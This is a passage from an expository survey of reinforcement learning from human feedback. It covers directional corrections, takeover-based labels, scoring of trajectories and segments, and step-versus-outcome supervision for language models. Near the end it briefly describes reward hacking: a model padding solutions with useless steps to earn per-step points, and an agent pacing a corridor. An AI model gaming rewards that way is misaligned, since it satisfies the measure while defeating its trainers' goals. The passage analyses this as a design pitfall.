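Beck and colleagues describe a similar case. The best angle is +1, the driver chose −1 and got a bad score, and the learner currently predicts −2. Moving away from −1 takes the learner further left, so a correct criticism makes its prediction worse. An agent that tried actions near its current one would soon discover this, but their learner trains only on recordings. They therefore let the program shrink the negative scores.

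On a lane-following task with little data, their best version outperformed a learner that imitated only the good actions. This shows that scored mistakes are useful, but not that a score of −0.3 is more useful than a plain no. Neither kind of feedback includes which way the learner should have steered.

### "More" or "less"

Corrective COACH asks for exactly that. For each control, the person may answer "more" ($h = +1$), "less" ($h = -1$) or nothing ($h = 0$). The program turns the answer into a target by adding a step of fixed size $e$ to the action $a$ that the agent took:

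$$a_{\text{target}} = a + h\,e$$

If the car accelerated at 1.3 and $e$ is 0.2, an answer of "more" sets the target at 1.5, and the program adjusts the policy towards it. In the original version, a second model predicts the person's corrections. When she keeps answering "more" in similar states, the prediction approaches 1 and the program takes almost the full step. When her answers alternate, which suggests that the action is about right, the prediction approaches 0 and the steps shrink.

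Giving a direction requires less knowledge than naming the best action. Suppose a person believes the ideal acceleration is between 2 and 4. She can't name the exact value, but if the agent chooses 1.3, she can answer "more" because the whole range is above 1.3. She could also answer "no", but then the learner would still have to find out whether to go up or down.

Her answers become less reliable as the agent gets closer to the ideal. If her sense of the ideal scatters around the truth with a standard deviation of 0.5, she gives the right direction 98 percent of the time when the car is off by 1, but only 69 percent when it is off by 0.25 and 58 percent when it is off by 0.1. A majority vote needs about 16 answers to be right 95 percent of the time at 0.25, and about 100 at 0.1. These are far fewer than the thousands of yes-or-no labels in the table above, because the evidence in each answer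 shrinks in proportion to the error, not its square. The comparison favours directions, since it assumes she can perceive the acceleration itself. But if her sense of the ideal is consistently off by 0.5, the agent will settle 0.5 away from the true ideal no matter how many answers she gives.

*Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces* tests a deep version of corrective COACH, which learns from camera images and replays stored corrections instead of predicting new ones. Ten people aged 20 to 27 used the arrow keys to train two simulated systems with continuous actions, a racing car and a small road-following robot, with 20 minutes for each. An older version used recorded demonstrations to learn how to interpret images, and recording them took the participants longer than the new method took to reach its best performance. An experienced teacher trained the real robot from scratch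 in six minutes. These tests used corrections rather than yes-or-no labels, but they show that people with no special training can teach continuous control one action at a time.

### A region where the person is indifferent

Scholten, Wout and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Feedback-based Exploration*, design their algorithm on the assumption that a person corrects an action only if it is off by more than some distance $d$, which they set at one eighth of each control's range. For accelerations from −5 to +5 metres per second squared, $d$ would be 1.25, so a person who thought 1.8 was best would not correct 1.3.

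Their method, PPMP, moves the action by at least $2d$ in the direction she gives. If the error is greater than $d$, a step of exactly $2d$ always brings the action closer to the ideal, even if it overshoots. The program keeps ten versions of the policy and moves the action further when they disagree more, so the steps are larger early on. As in CAIR, her corrections make the large adjustments and the environment's reward guides the fine ones.

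PPMP performed almost as well when a simulated teacher gave some wrong directions, whereas deep corrective COACH failed once more than 10 percent of them were wrong. Three people then trained agents with both methods, and deep corrective COACH failed again because their feedback was inconsistent. This seems to conflict with its success when ten people taught driving, but the tasks may explain the difference. It is easy to see that a racing car is drifting to the left of the road. In Mountain Car, one of the tasks Scholten and colleagues used, a teacher has to understand that the car must first roll backwards before she can say which way to push it.

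In a further test, the simulated teacher could fly a lunar lander but not land it. The PPMP agent learned to land from the reward, so the teacher's directions were useful even though the teacher could not identify the best action in the final stage. Again, this works only if someone has written a reward for good landings.

### How many labels a direction saves

*CueLearner* compares directions with yes-or-no labels and demonstrations on the same tasks. In a billiards game, the agent chooses which direction to strike the cue ball, and in a navigation task, a four-legged robot chooses which direction to walk. The agents receive a reward only for potting a ball or reaching the goal, and the robot also loses points for a collision. The labels train a network that guides the agent's early attempts.

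For directions, this network predicts how an action should change. The program applies the predicted change, feeds the new action back into the network, and repeats this until the changes become small. The program can therefore correct actions that no one has labelled. The table shows how many labels of each kind gave a comparable benefit.

| Task | Directions | Yes-or-no labels | Demonstrations |
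|---|---|---|---|
| Billiards | 500 to 1,000 | About five times as many | About as many |
| Walking to a goal | 350 to 500 | Almost ten times as many | 50 to 100 |

The yes-or-no teacher, a program, approved any direction within 5 degrees of the right one in billiards and within 20 degrees in the walking task, because these tolerances worked best. A random direction has a 1 in 36 chance of falling within 5 degrees of the right one, so a yes or no about it carries about 0.18 bits, compared with about 1 bit for "clockwise" or "anticlockwise". This difference fits the fivefold saving in billiards. At 20 degrees, a yes or no carries about 0.5 bits, so information per answer explains only a small part of the almost tenfold saving in the walking task.

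Simulated teachers gave all these labels without mistakes, so the comparison measures how much a learner gets out of each kind of answer, not how well people can supply it. In a final test, the experimenters gave 500 directions in less than 40 minutes, or under five seconds each, choosing between "clockwise", "counterclockwise" and "already optimal". The trained robot then walked through real obstacle courses with only minor scrapes. At the same pace, ten times as many yes-or-no labels would have taken more than six hours, although each might be quicker to give.

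### When a direction points the wrong way

With one control, the direction that improves an action is usually also the direction of the best action, but with two controls these can differ. For example, braking and steering share a car's limited tyre grip. Suppose the best way through a bend is to brake gently and steer sharply, but the car brakes hard and steers only a little. Steering more sharply while still braking hard will make it skid. The feedback "steer less" would improve the current action, even though the best action involves steering more.

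The algorithms also differ in which of these answers they expect. *CueLearner* defines feedback as the direction in which the action value rises fastest. The simulated teacher for deep corrective COACH instead compares each action with a trained policy's choice and points towards that choice. A person who gives one kind of answer when the algorithm expects the other would sometimes mislead it, even if she knew the task perfectly.

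A designer can avoid some of these conflicts by choosing the controls well. The small road-following robot has two driven wheels, and its program sets the speed of each. To turn left without slowing down, it has to slow the left wheel and speed up the right. The experimenters converted the two wheel speeds into a forward speed and a turning speed, so that each arrow key made one change a person could understand. For a seven-joint arm, it may be easier to correct the position of the hand and have the program calculate the joint movements.

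Corrections can also cancel out when several actions are good, a problem similar to the one CAIR has when it blends the choices of two learners. This happens, for example, if a teacher sends the car to the left of an obstacle half of the time and to the right the other half. The teacher can avoid it by always choosing the same side. In one test of *CueLearner*, about 500 consistent directions were enough to make the robot pass obstacles on the chosen side 96 percent of the time.

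Directions also work less well when an action needs a large change. The walking robot had a success rate of 68 percent in surroundings unlike those it had trained in. Learning unrestricted corrections from directional labels lowered this to 61 percent and raised the share of attempts that ended in a collision from 4 to 21 percent. When a planning program supplied the corrections directly, the success rate was 93 percent. Good corrections therefore existed, but the network could not learn them from many labels that each gave only a little information.

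### A correction as a set of acceptable actions

Another weakness of deep corrective COACH is that it replays old corrections. Suppose the teacher said "more" when the car accelerated at 1.3, and the program stored the target 1.5. Later, the car has learned to accelerate at 2.0, and the ideal is 2.2. Each time the program replays the old target, it pulls the car back towards 1.5. Designers therefore often keep only recent corrections, which discards information that may still be useful.

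Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2026), in *From Action Labels to Sets*, solve this by changing what a correction means. In their method, CLIC, "more" at 1.3 means that a good action lies closer to 1.5 than to 1.3, and so above 1.4, rather than "do 1.5". This lower bound still holds when the car reaches 2.0. If later corrections add "above 1.9" and "below 2.5", the overlap narrows to between 1.9 and 2.5, and the learner shifts its policy towards that range.

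When an agent has several controls, the actions closer to the target than to the old action still make up half of all possible actions. CLIC narrows this set to a cone around the direction of the correction, and the designer sets the cone's width according to how much she trusts the teacher's directions. When a simulated teacher's directions were 45 degrees off, performance fell if the cone was narrower than 90 degrees, because the good actions could lie outside it.

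If the person takes over and demonstrates an action, CLIC can instead accept every action within a certain distance of it. In either case, CLIC assumes only that the set contains at least one good action. Li and colleagues prove that if this assumption holds and the person keeps correcting bad actions, the corrections eventually leave only good ones. The proof covers a single state with one connected region of good actions. In practice, the exact same state seldom recurs, so the method relies on the network to generalise between similar states.

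CLIC was tested on four simulated robot tasks, including pushing a T-shaped block into place and lifting an object with two arms. A scripted expert gave the corrections. The comparison here is with diffusion policy, a widely used method that treats every correction as an exact target to imitate.

| Feedback from the simulated expert | Average success, CLIC | Average success, diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|
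| The expert's own actions | 95% | 96% |
| The same actions with random errors | 91% | 34% |
| Directions with a small fixed step | 93% | 2% |

Treating corrections as sets reduces performance very little when the corrections are exact and improves it greatly when they are not. Similarly, the tolerant reading of a yes works better than the strict one when teachers are imperfect.

Deep corrective COACH, which was designed for directions, succeeded 39 percent of the time with them. Part of CLIC's lead comes from its policy, which can favour several separate actions at once, such as passing on the left and passing on the right. A version of CLIC with a simple bell-curve policy succeeded 65 percent of the time. The difference between 39 and 65 percent is therefore the better measure of the benefit of reading corrections as sets, although the simple version did worse than deep corrective COACH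 on one of the four tasks.

Li and colleagues also taught a real robot arm to catch a ball. The task was too fast for them to demonstrate with their equipment, so the teacher gave occasional directions for moving the arm or closing the hand. By the end of training, the robot caught the ball on the first attempt 40 percent of the time and always caught it by the second. In a pouring task, the teacher took over completely during the first 16 episodes, then switched to directions for small adjustments. The easiest kind of feedback to give can therefore change as the agent improves.

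### Yes and no from a takeover

A takeover can also produce binary labels without anyone having to give them. One example is proxy value propagation, which Peng and colleagues published in 2023. As Li and colleagues describe it, the program learns to prefer the person's action to the robot's recorded one, which amounts to a yes for the person's action and a no for the robot's. The person has to do better than the robot but doesn't have to know the best action.

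In Li and colleagues' tests with error-free takeovers, proxy value propagation succeeded 44 percent of the time at pushing the block and never in the other three tasks. Li and colleagues argue that a pair of labels constrains the policy too little in a continuous space. If the car brakes at 1 and the person brakes at 2, a policy can favor 2 over 1 and still brake at 5 much of the time. But they ran every method within the same training procedure, so these results may understate how well proxy value propagation works in the setting Peng and colleagues designed it for.

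The moments when the person doesn't take over carry information too. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model the decision to intervene. In their model, the person compares the value of what she would do with the value of what she expects the robot to do, and subtracts a cost $c$ for the effort of stepping in. The probability that she takes over is

$$\Phi\big(Q_{\text{person}} - Q_{\text{robot}} - c\big)$$

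where $\Phi$ is the S-shaped curve that belongs to the bell curve. With a cost of 1, she steps in 16 percent of the time when the two actions are equally good, half of the time when hers is better by 1, and 98 percent of the time when it is better by 3. Her silence therefore means that the robot's expected action was good enough not to be worth the trouble. The effort of intervening sets the tolerance, so a more awkward controller makes for a more lenient teacher.

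People often act before the robot does, in response to what they think it is about to do, so the program learns a second network that represents their expectations. MILE matched or beat the best of the other methods after 15 episodes in each of four simulated tasks, with takeovers in less than 30 percent of the steps.

These results come from simulated people who decided when to intervene using the same formula the learner assumed. A real person may also stay silent because she is distracted, and Korkmaz and Bıyık's model would count that silence as approval.

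## Verdicts on longer stretches of behaviour

A trainer who gives scores, directions or corrections still responds to one action at a time. But a car that speeds up by 0.1 metres per second at each step may look dangerous only after many steps. Gajcin and colleagues therefore proposed ITERS (Iterative Reward Shaping), which lets the trainer watch whole trajectories and mark the parts she dislikes.

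### Marking a stretch and explaining it

ITERS begins with a reward formula that may be wrong. The agent trains on it for 10,000 or 20,000 steps, depending on the task, and the program shows the person the ten trajectories that scored highest under the current reward. If the formula rewards bad behaviour, these trajectories are the most likely to contain it. The person marks the first and last step of any stretch she objects to. The agent then trains again with a penalty for similar behaviour, and the cycle repeats until she is satisfied or the program reaches its limit on rounds.

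She can also explain each mark by naming a feature of the state, such as the car's speed, or an action, such as the command to change lanes. Alternatively, she can write a short rule, for example that the agent ordered stock more than five times in a week.

The idea of using explanations comes from EXPAND, a method that Guan and colleagues published in 2021. As Gajcin and colleagues describe it, a person who gives feedback on a single state also points out which features mattered, and the program creates extra examples by varying the other features. ITERS does the same with stretches of behaviour, making 10,000 variants of each marked stretch by keeping whatever the person named and filling in the rest at random. If the person wrote a rule, ITERS generates random stretches that satisfy it.

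Suppose she marks a stretch in which the car moves left, right and left again, and gives its sideways position as the reason. The variants all contain the same zigzag, but the other cars are in random places. A neural network trained on them learns that the zigzag is bad whatever the traffic. If she would have accepted a zigzag that avoided a crash, her explanation was too broad, and training on the 10,000 variants teaches the network the same mistake.

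The network, $R_s$, predicts how many times the person has marked behaviour like the agent's most recent steps. Its output becomes a penalty:

$$r_t = R_{\text{env}}(s_t, a_t) - \lambda\, R_s(\text{recent steps})$$

Here $R_{\text{env}}$ is the original reward and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. (Gajcin and colleagues print a plus sign but describe the term as a penalty.) The penalty for a recurring fault grows each time the person marks it, so the person never has to say how bad the fault is.

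In the experiments, a marked stretch could contain at most five or seven steps. Over five steps, the speeding car gains 0.5 metres per second, or 1.7 percent, which is too little to see. The person could mark five steps near the end of the acceleration, when the car is travelling at almost 40 metres per second, and give speed as the reason. But the network would then learn to penalise high speed, which the person could have judged from a single moment. To penalise the gradual increase itself, a designer would have to raise the limit and train the network on much longer stretches.

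### Few marks, many trajectories to watch

Gajcin and colleagues tested ITERS on three tasks. In each, they left something out of the reward formula and had a program mark the resulting fault.

| Task | What the reward formula leaves out | What the program marked | Explanation | Average number of marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | A cost for turning | Four turns in a row | Action | 3 |
| Highway | A cost for changing lanes | More than two lane changes in five steps | Feature | 123.33 |
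| Inventory control | The cost of deliveries | More than five orders in a week | Rule | 4.34 |

In the grid world, each step forward lost the agent one point, reaching the goal earned one point, and turning carried no penalty. An agent trained on this formula turned on the spot and never reached the goal. After training with ITERS, the agents in the grid world and in inventory control did about as well as agents trained on the correct formula. On the highway, the correct and faulty formulas led to nearly the same total reward, so Gajcin and colleagues counted lane changes instead. The count fell to the level of an agent trained on the correct formula only with the largest of the three penalty strengths they tried.

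In the grid world, the agent learned fastest with a penalty strength of 0.1 and more slowly at 0.2. Gajcin and colleagues suspect that the larger penalty fell on every action and so discouraged good behaviour too.

Even three marks could take a lot of work, because a person would have to find the faults before marking them. With ten trajectories in each of 50 rounds, she would watch up to 500 walks through the grid to place those three marks, and up to 500 drives to place the 123 on the highway. She could stop earlier if the agent already behaved well.

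The highway task shows that some faults lie in a series of actions rather than in any single one. The third lane change in five steps may be as sensible as the first, and the person objects only to the number of lane changes. If she had to label each action separately, she would approve one lane change and reject another that looked the same, and an algorithm that stores labels with the current state alone would treat her labels as inconsistent. The task had five discrete commands and no human participants, so it could not test whether people judge a long stretch more easily than a small change in speed.

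The highway agent has the same difficulty. Its input includes the current positions and speeds of the cars but not its own recent lane changes, so it can only learn to change lanes less often, not to stop after the second change.

### One score for a whole drive

If a person answers "no" about a stretch of five actions, any combination of one or more of them could have been bad, which leaves 31 possibilities. With ten actions there are 1,023. The learner can narrow these down only by comparing verdicts on different stretches.

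Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, worked out how to do this when the person gives each trajectory a score equal to the sum of its rewards. Suppose the car faces the same situation five times in a drive and either holds its speed or speeds up. One drive with four holds and one acceleration scores 2, and another with two holds and three accelerations scores −4. If $h$ and $u$ are the rewards for the two actions, then

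$$4h + u = 2, \qquad 2h + 3u = -4$$

The only solution is $h = 1$ and $u = -2$, so two scores are enough to work out the reward for each action, even though nobody judged an individual action. Real scores contain errors, so the learner collects scores for many drives and uses least squares to find the rewards that minimise the total squared difference between predicted and actual scores.

The method can't value two actions separately if they always occur together. If the car brakes before every lane change, the learner can estimate only their combined value from the scores. To separate them, it has to try one without the other. To encourage this, one of Efroni and colleagues' algorithms adds random noise to its estimated rewards, with more noise where the estimates are less certain, and then follows the policy that looks best under the noisy estimates.

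They measure success by regret, the total reward lost compared with the best policy. For $S$ states, $A$ actions, episodes of $H$ steps and $K$ episodes, the regret of their practical algorithm is at most on the order of

$$S^2 A^{3/2} H^{3/2} \sqrt{K}$$

up to logarithmic factors, if the number of state-action pairs is at least $H$. A learner that receives a reward after every action can achieve $H\sqrt{SAK}$. Both grow with $\sqrt{K}$, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero either way. But the first guarantee is weaker by a factor of $S^{3/2} A H^{1/2}$, which is 88 times as large for the car's 441 combinations of acceleration and steering as for its five commands. Efroni and colleagues leave open how much of this gap a better algorithm could close.

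A person who scores whole drives doesn't have to compare similar accelerations, but the learner still has to estimate the reward for each one. With 441 actions in each of 100 states, there are 44,100 unknown rewards, and each drive gives only one equation. A learner that assumes similar actions have similar rewards would need far fewer drives, just as it would need far fewer labels if people judged single actions.

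### Shorter segments help a yes or no more than a sum

Gajcin and colleagues objected to this kind of score because people who are not experts may find it hard to estimate a sum of rewards. They ask for yes-or-no feedback on a stretch instead. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, compared the two kinds of answer. They divide an episode of $H$ steps into $m$ equal segments, and the learner receives one answer per segment. The answer is either the sum of the rewards, with some noise, or a thumbs up or down. If the rewards in the segment add up to $x$, the probability of a thumbs up is

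$$\mu(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

This curve is steep near zero and almost flat elsewhere. The table shows how this affects a segment in which every action is worth 0.5 and one in which a single action is worth 0. The last column gives roughly how many labels the learner needs on each kind of segment to pick the better one 95 percent of the time.

| Actions in the segment | Rate of yes, all good | Rate of yes, one worth 0 | Labels needed on each |
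|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 50% | 90 |
| 5 | 92% | 88% | 250 |
| 20 | 99.995% | 99.993% | 380,000 |

A long, mostly good segment gets a yes whether or not it contains a mediocre action. The regret bound for binary answers therefore contains the factor

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{H\, r_{\max}}{2m}\right)$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward an action can have. With $H = 100$ and $r_{\max} = 0.5$, the values in their experiments, this factor is about 70 billion for one segment, 12 for ten segments and 1.3 if each action gets its own label. Du and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid a factor of nearly this size in the worst case.

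With summed scores, the number of segments hardly matters. A learner that receives ten scores can add them up to get the score for the whole drive, with the same total noise. The separate scores contain more detail, but it helps little because the learner only has to find the policies that earn the most over a whole drive. In simulations with a few states and five actions, regret fell rapidly with more segments when the answers were binary and barely changed when they were sums, as the theory predicted.

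Both results depend on how Du and colleagues model the person. In the summed case, the noise arises separately at each step and adds up, but a person scoring a long drive might forget its beginning. In the binary case, good and bad actions offset each other, so 99 good actions outweigh one crash, even though a real trainer would say no to that drive.

Suppose instead that she says no whenever a stretch contains at least one bad action, as the simulated user in ITERS did with zigzags. If each action independently has a 5 percent chance of being bad, a stretch of 100 actions gets a yes only 0.6 percent of the time, so her answer again gives almost no information. A stretch of 14 actions gets a yes about half the time, which is close to the most informative length. If the chance of a bad action falls to 0.5 percent, the most informative length rises to about 138. She should therefore judge longer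 stretches as the agent improves. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* likewise suggests that the learner could adjust the length during training, but adds that the person should also be able to choose a length that suits her.

Du and colleagues expect people to find segments easier to evaluate than single actions or whole trajectories, because a segment can be a recognisable manoeuvre such as parking or crossing a junction. Their theory does not yet cover segments defined this way, because manoeuvres differ in length and the proofs require segments of equal length.

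### Six kinds of feedback on the same tasks

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, compared several kinds of answer in ten simulated tasks. Seven involved continuous control, mostly of walking or swimming bodies, and three were driving tasks with discrete actions. A program supplied 10,000 answers of each kind. Four of the kinds concerned segments of up to 50 steps:

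- a score from 1 to 10
- a choice between two segments
- a demonstration
- a corrected version of the agent's segment

For the other two kinds, the program sorted similar state-action pairs into clusters. It then reported either each cluster's average reward or which of two clusters was better.

The learner estimated a reward function from the answers, and an agent trained on that function. Descriptions and choices between clusters generally produced the best agents, although demonstrations did better in the swimming task. Choices between segments, the usual method, did no better than several alternatives. In three tasks, some kinds of feedback produced agents as good as the expert, but in others, even agents trained with error-free feedback did much worse than one trained on the true reward.

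Descriptions come closest to labelling single actions, because each cluster contains individual state-action pairs. Their success suggests that a learner benefits from fine-grained judgements when the teacher can supply them. However, the comparison favours descriptions, because the program averaged the true rewards of everything in a cluster, which no person could do. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions would be hard to collect in practice.

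They also added errors to the answers. For choices between segments, they added noise to the underlying rewards, so the simulated teacher made mistakes mostly when two segments were almost equally good. This models human error more realistically than earlier tests of binary action labels, which flipped every label with the same probability. With these errors, the rewards learned from scores and from choices between segments matched the true rewards less well, while those learned from descriptions were less affected. But a good match did not guarantee a good agent. A simulated humanoid came close to expert performance in one task with learned rewards that matched the true ones poorly, while a four-legged robot did badly in another despite a close match.

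Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, argue for rating one clip at a time. A person who chooses between two bad clips cannot say that both are bad, but she can if she rates each as "bad", "neutral" or "good". Their method, R4, picks one clip from each rating class, predicts the total reward of each, and adjusts its predictions to put the clips in the same order as their ratings. An earlier method pushed all "good" clips towards the same total, but R4 lets their totals differ. In simulated robot tasks, R4 matched or beat other methods based on ratings or choices. The learner must again work out which actions within each clip earned the rating.

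### How well people judge clips

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) comes closest to testing clip length with people, who chose between pairs of short clips. Longer clips taught the learner more per clip but less per frame. When clips were very short, people spent most of their time working out what was going on. Beyond a certain point, the time they needed grew roughly in proportion to clip length, so the researchers used the shortest clips for which this was true. In Atari games, longer clips were also often easier to compare than single frames because they gave more context.

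These observations support the claim that longer stretches are easier to judge, up to a point. A person needs enough context to understand the situation, but beyond that, extra footage takes longer to watch and makes it harder to tell which action mattered. When Kharyal and colleagues had people rate robot behaviour in two tasks, the participants reported a low mental workload, but their ratings differed considerably from one another.

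In *AlignDiff* (2023), people watched pairs of videos of a simulated two-legged walker and said which one moved faster, or that the two were equal. Their answers agreed with the simulator 85.6 percent of the time, and 97 percent of the time when they did not answer "equal", which implies that they called about 12 percent of the pairs equal. People who watch a whole clip can therefore judge relative speed very reliably, at least when they do not call the speeds equal. The accuracy depends on how much the speeds in the pairs differed, so the result is little evidence of how well people judge small differences. Judging which walker is faster is also easier than judging which speed is better.

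Three of the annotators also compared the same 100 pairs. Leaving out the "equal" answers, all three agreed 99 percent of the time about speed and 86 percent of the time about which walker moved more like a human. If their mistakes were independent, 86 percent agreement means each gave the usual answer about 95 percent of the time. In Yu and colleagues' robot-arm experiment, where people called single moves good or bad, the corresponding estimate was 86 percent. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed and the people judging the arm had no "equal" button for difficult cases.

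Agreement also doesn't mean that people prefer the behaviour that earns the most reward. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared segments of robot behaviour. For one kind of comparison, the paper reports that most of them preferred the segment with the lower true reward, because a high-scoring movement can look clumsy or indirect. A preference for graceful movement will teach the wrong thing to a robot that only has to reach a target quickly, but it may be a better guide than the reward formula if people have to live with the robot. The interface also displayed each segment's total reward to help with close calls, so the volunteers' labels are a poor measure of how well people judge unaided.

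Longer clips also give people more to weigh. One drive may be faster and the other smoother, and two people who see both equally well can still choose differently. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* describes a proposal by Bhatia and colleagues to ask about each criterion separately. It also warns that comparing two trajectories may take more time and mental effort than giving feedback on actions, even though the person answers fewer questions. *FARPLS* (2024) presents a labelling system meant to reduce this effort by helping people understand robot trajectories before they compare them.

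### Steps of reasoning in language models

Language models are the largest application of human feedback, and training them raises the same question of how much behaviour to judge at once. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so each token is an action, chosen from many thousands. Hardly anyone could say whether a single token was the best one, and often many would do equally well. People therefore usually judge whole answers, which are trajectories. When a model solves a mathematical problem, they can also judge each step of its reasoning, which is a segment of perhaps a few dozen tokens.

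*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) illustrates the choice between outcome and process supervision with an assistant that reaches a legal verdict in twelve steps. Outcome supervision tells the learner only whether the final verdict was right, while process supervision also tells it whether each step was correct. A step can be correct without being the best one, so several possible next steps can all get a yes. The person judging the steps has to be able to check the reasoning, but she doesn't need to know how she would have continued it.

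In 2023, Lightman and colleagues had people check the steps of mathematical solutions written by a model and released about 800,000 of these labels as the PRM800K dataset. They used the labels to train a verifier, a second model that predicts whether each step is correct, to help select the best of many solutions. According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), using this verifier improved performance by about 8 percent over one trained only on final answers, a gain that would otherwise have taken roughly eight times as much training compute.

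In this case, finer labels helped, and people could supply them. Someone can check that $2x = 6$ gives $x = 3$ without knowing what the model will write next, whereas in driving, whether a small increase in speed is good depends on what the car does afterwards. People who label each step can also mark faulty reasoning in a solution that they would approve if they judged only its correct final answer.

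However, a correct step may be useless. A model that earned a point for each correct step could collect points by restating the problem or multiplying both sides of an equation by 2, like the agent that paced back and forth in the corridor. Its trainer would need to reward progress as well as correctness.

Labels made by machines can measure progress. *AutoPSV* (2024) trains a verifier on final answers alone. The verifier estimates the probability that a partial solution will end in a correct answer. If this estimate drops from one step to the next by more than a chosen percentage, the program labels the step as an error. A fall from 0.80 to 0.32, for example, is a drop of 60 percent. Nobody has to check the steps, but the labels can be no better than the verifier's estimates.

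The change in the estimated probability of success is also an estimate of the step's advantage, which a person's feedback is meant to supply in advantage-based COACH. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that the advantages of any policy can serve as ideal rewards for steps, but that using action values as the rewards can lead to a worse policy.

If a model's reward for each step is the step's value, meaning the probability of success after it, the model can learn to write more steps. Ten steps that leave this probability at 0.8 earn 8 points in total, while a solution that takes three steps at 0.9 earns only 2.7. If the reward is instead the change in probability, steps that leave it unchanged earn nothing, and the total is the final probability minus the initial one, however many steps the model takes.

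Jia and colleagues also question whether step labels are worth what they cost to collect. They prove that learning from outcomes alone is statistically no harder than learning from a reward at every step, apart from factors that grow polynomially with the number of steps. The learner fits a reward for each step so that the rewards add up to the observed outcomes, much as Efroni and colleagues do with scores for whole drives. For any policy, the error in its predicted value is at most on the order of

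$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \log |\mathcal{R}|}{n}}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ is the number of trajectories and $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of reward functions that the learner considers. The coefficient $C$ measures how well the data cover the policy's behaviour. It is the largest ratio between how often the policy reaches a state and takes a given action there, and how often this happened in the data.

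Suppose the data contain two actions equally often at each of 20 steps, and the new policy always chooses the first. If the choice does not affect which state comes next, the coverage measure $C$ is 2. An older measure, which compares whole trajectories, would be $2^{20}$, about a million. Jia and colleagues' proof depends only on the smaller number, which is why a single outcome can be almost as useful as a label on every step.

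This advantage can disappear in a language model, because its state is the entire text so far. Two solutions that differ in their first token never share a state again, so the last state and action identify the whole solution, and $C$ in the example rises to a million. Outcome labels may still work as well as step labels, but the theorem no longer guarantees that a modest number of either is enough.

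Jia and colleagues conclude that if step labels do better in practice, the likely reason is that current algorithms make poor use of outcomes. As evidence that human step labels may be less necessary than they seemed, they cite methods that derive step labels automatically from outcomes, and 2025 work by Guo and colleagues that learned from outcomes directly. But the polynomial factor in their theorem can still mean many more trajectories. For a solution of 100 steps, $H^{3/2}$ is 1,000, and since the error shrinks only with the square root of $n$, offsetting a factor of that size would take a million times as many trajectories. The bound is a worst case, so it does not show that outcome labels need that many, but step labels could still be worth collecting on long problems.
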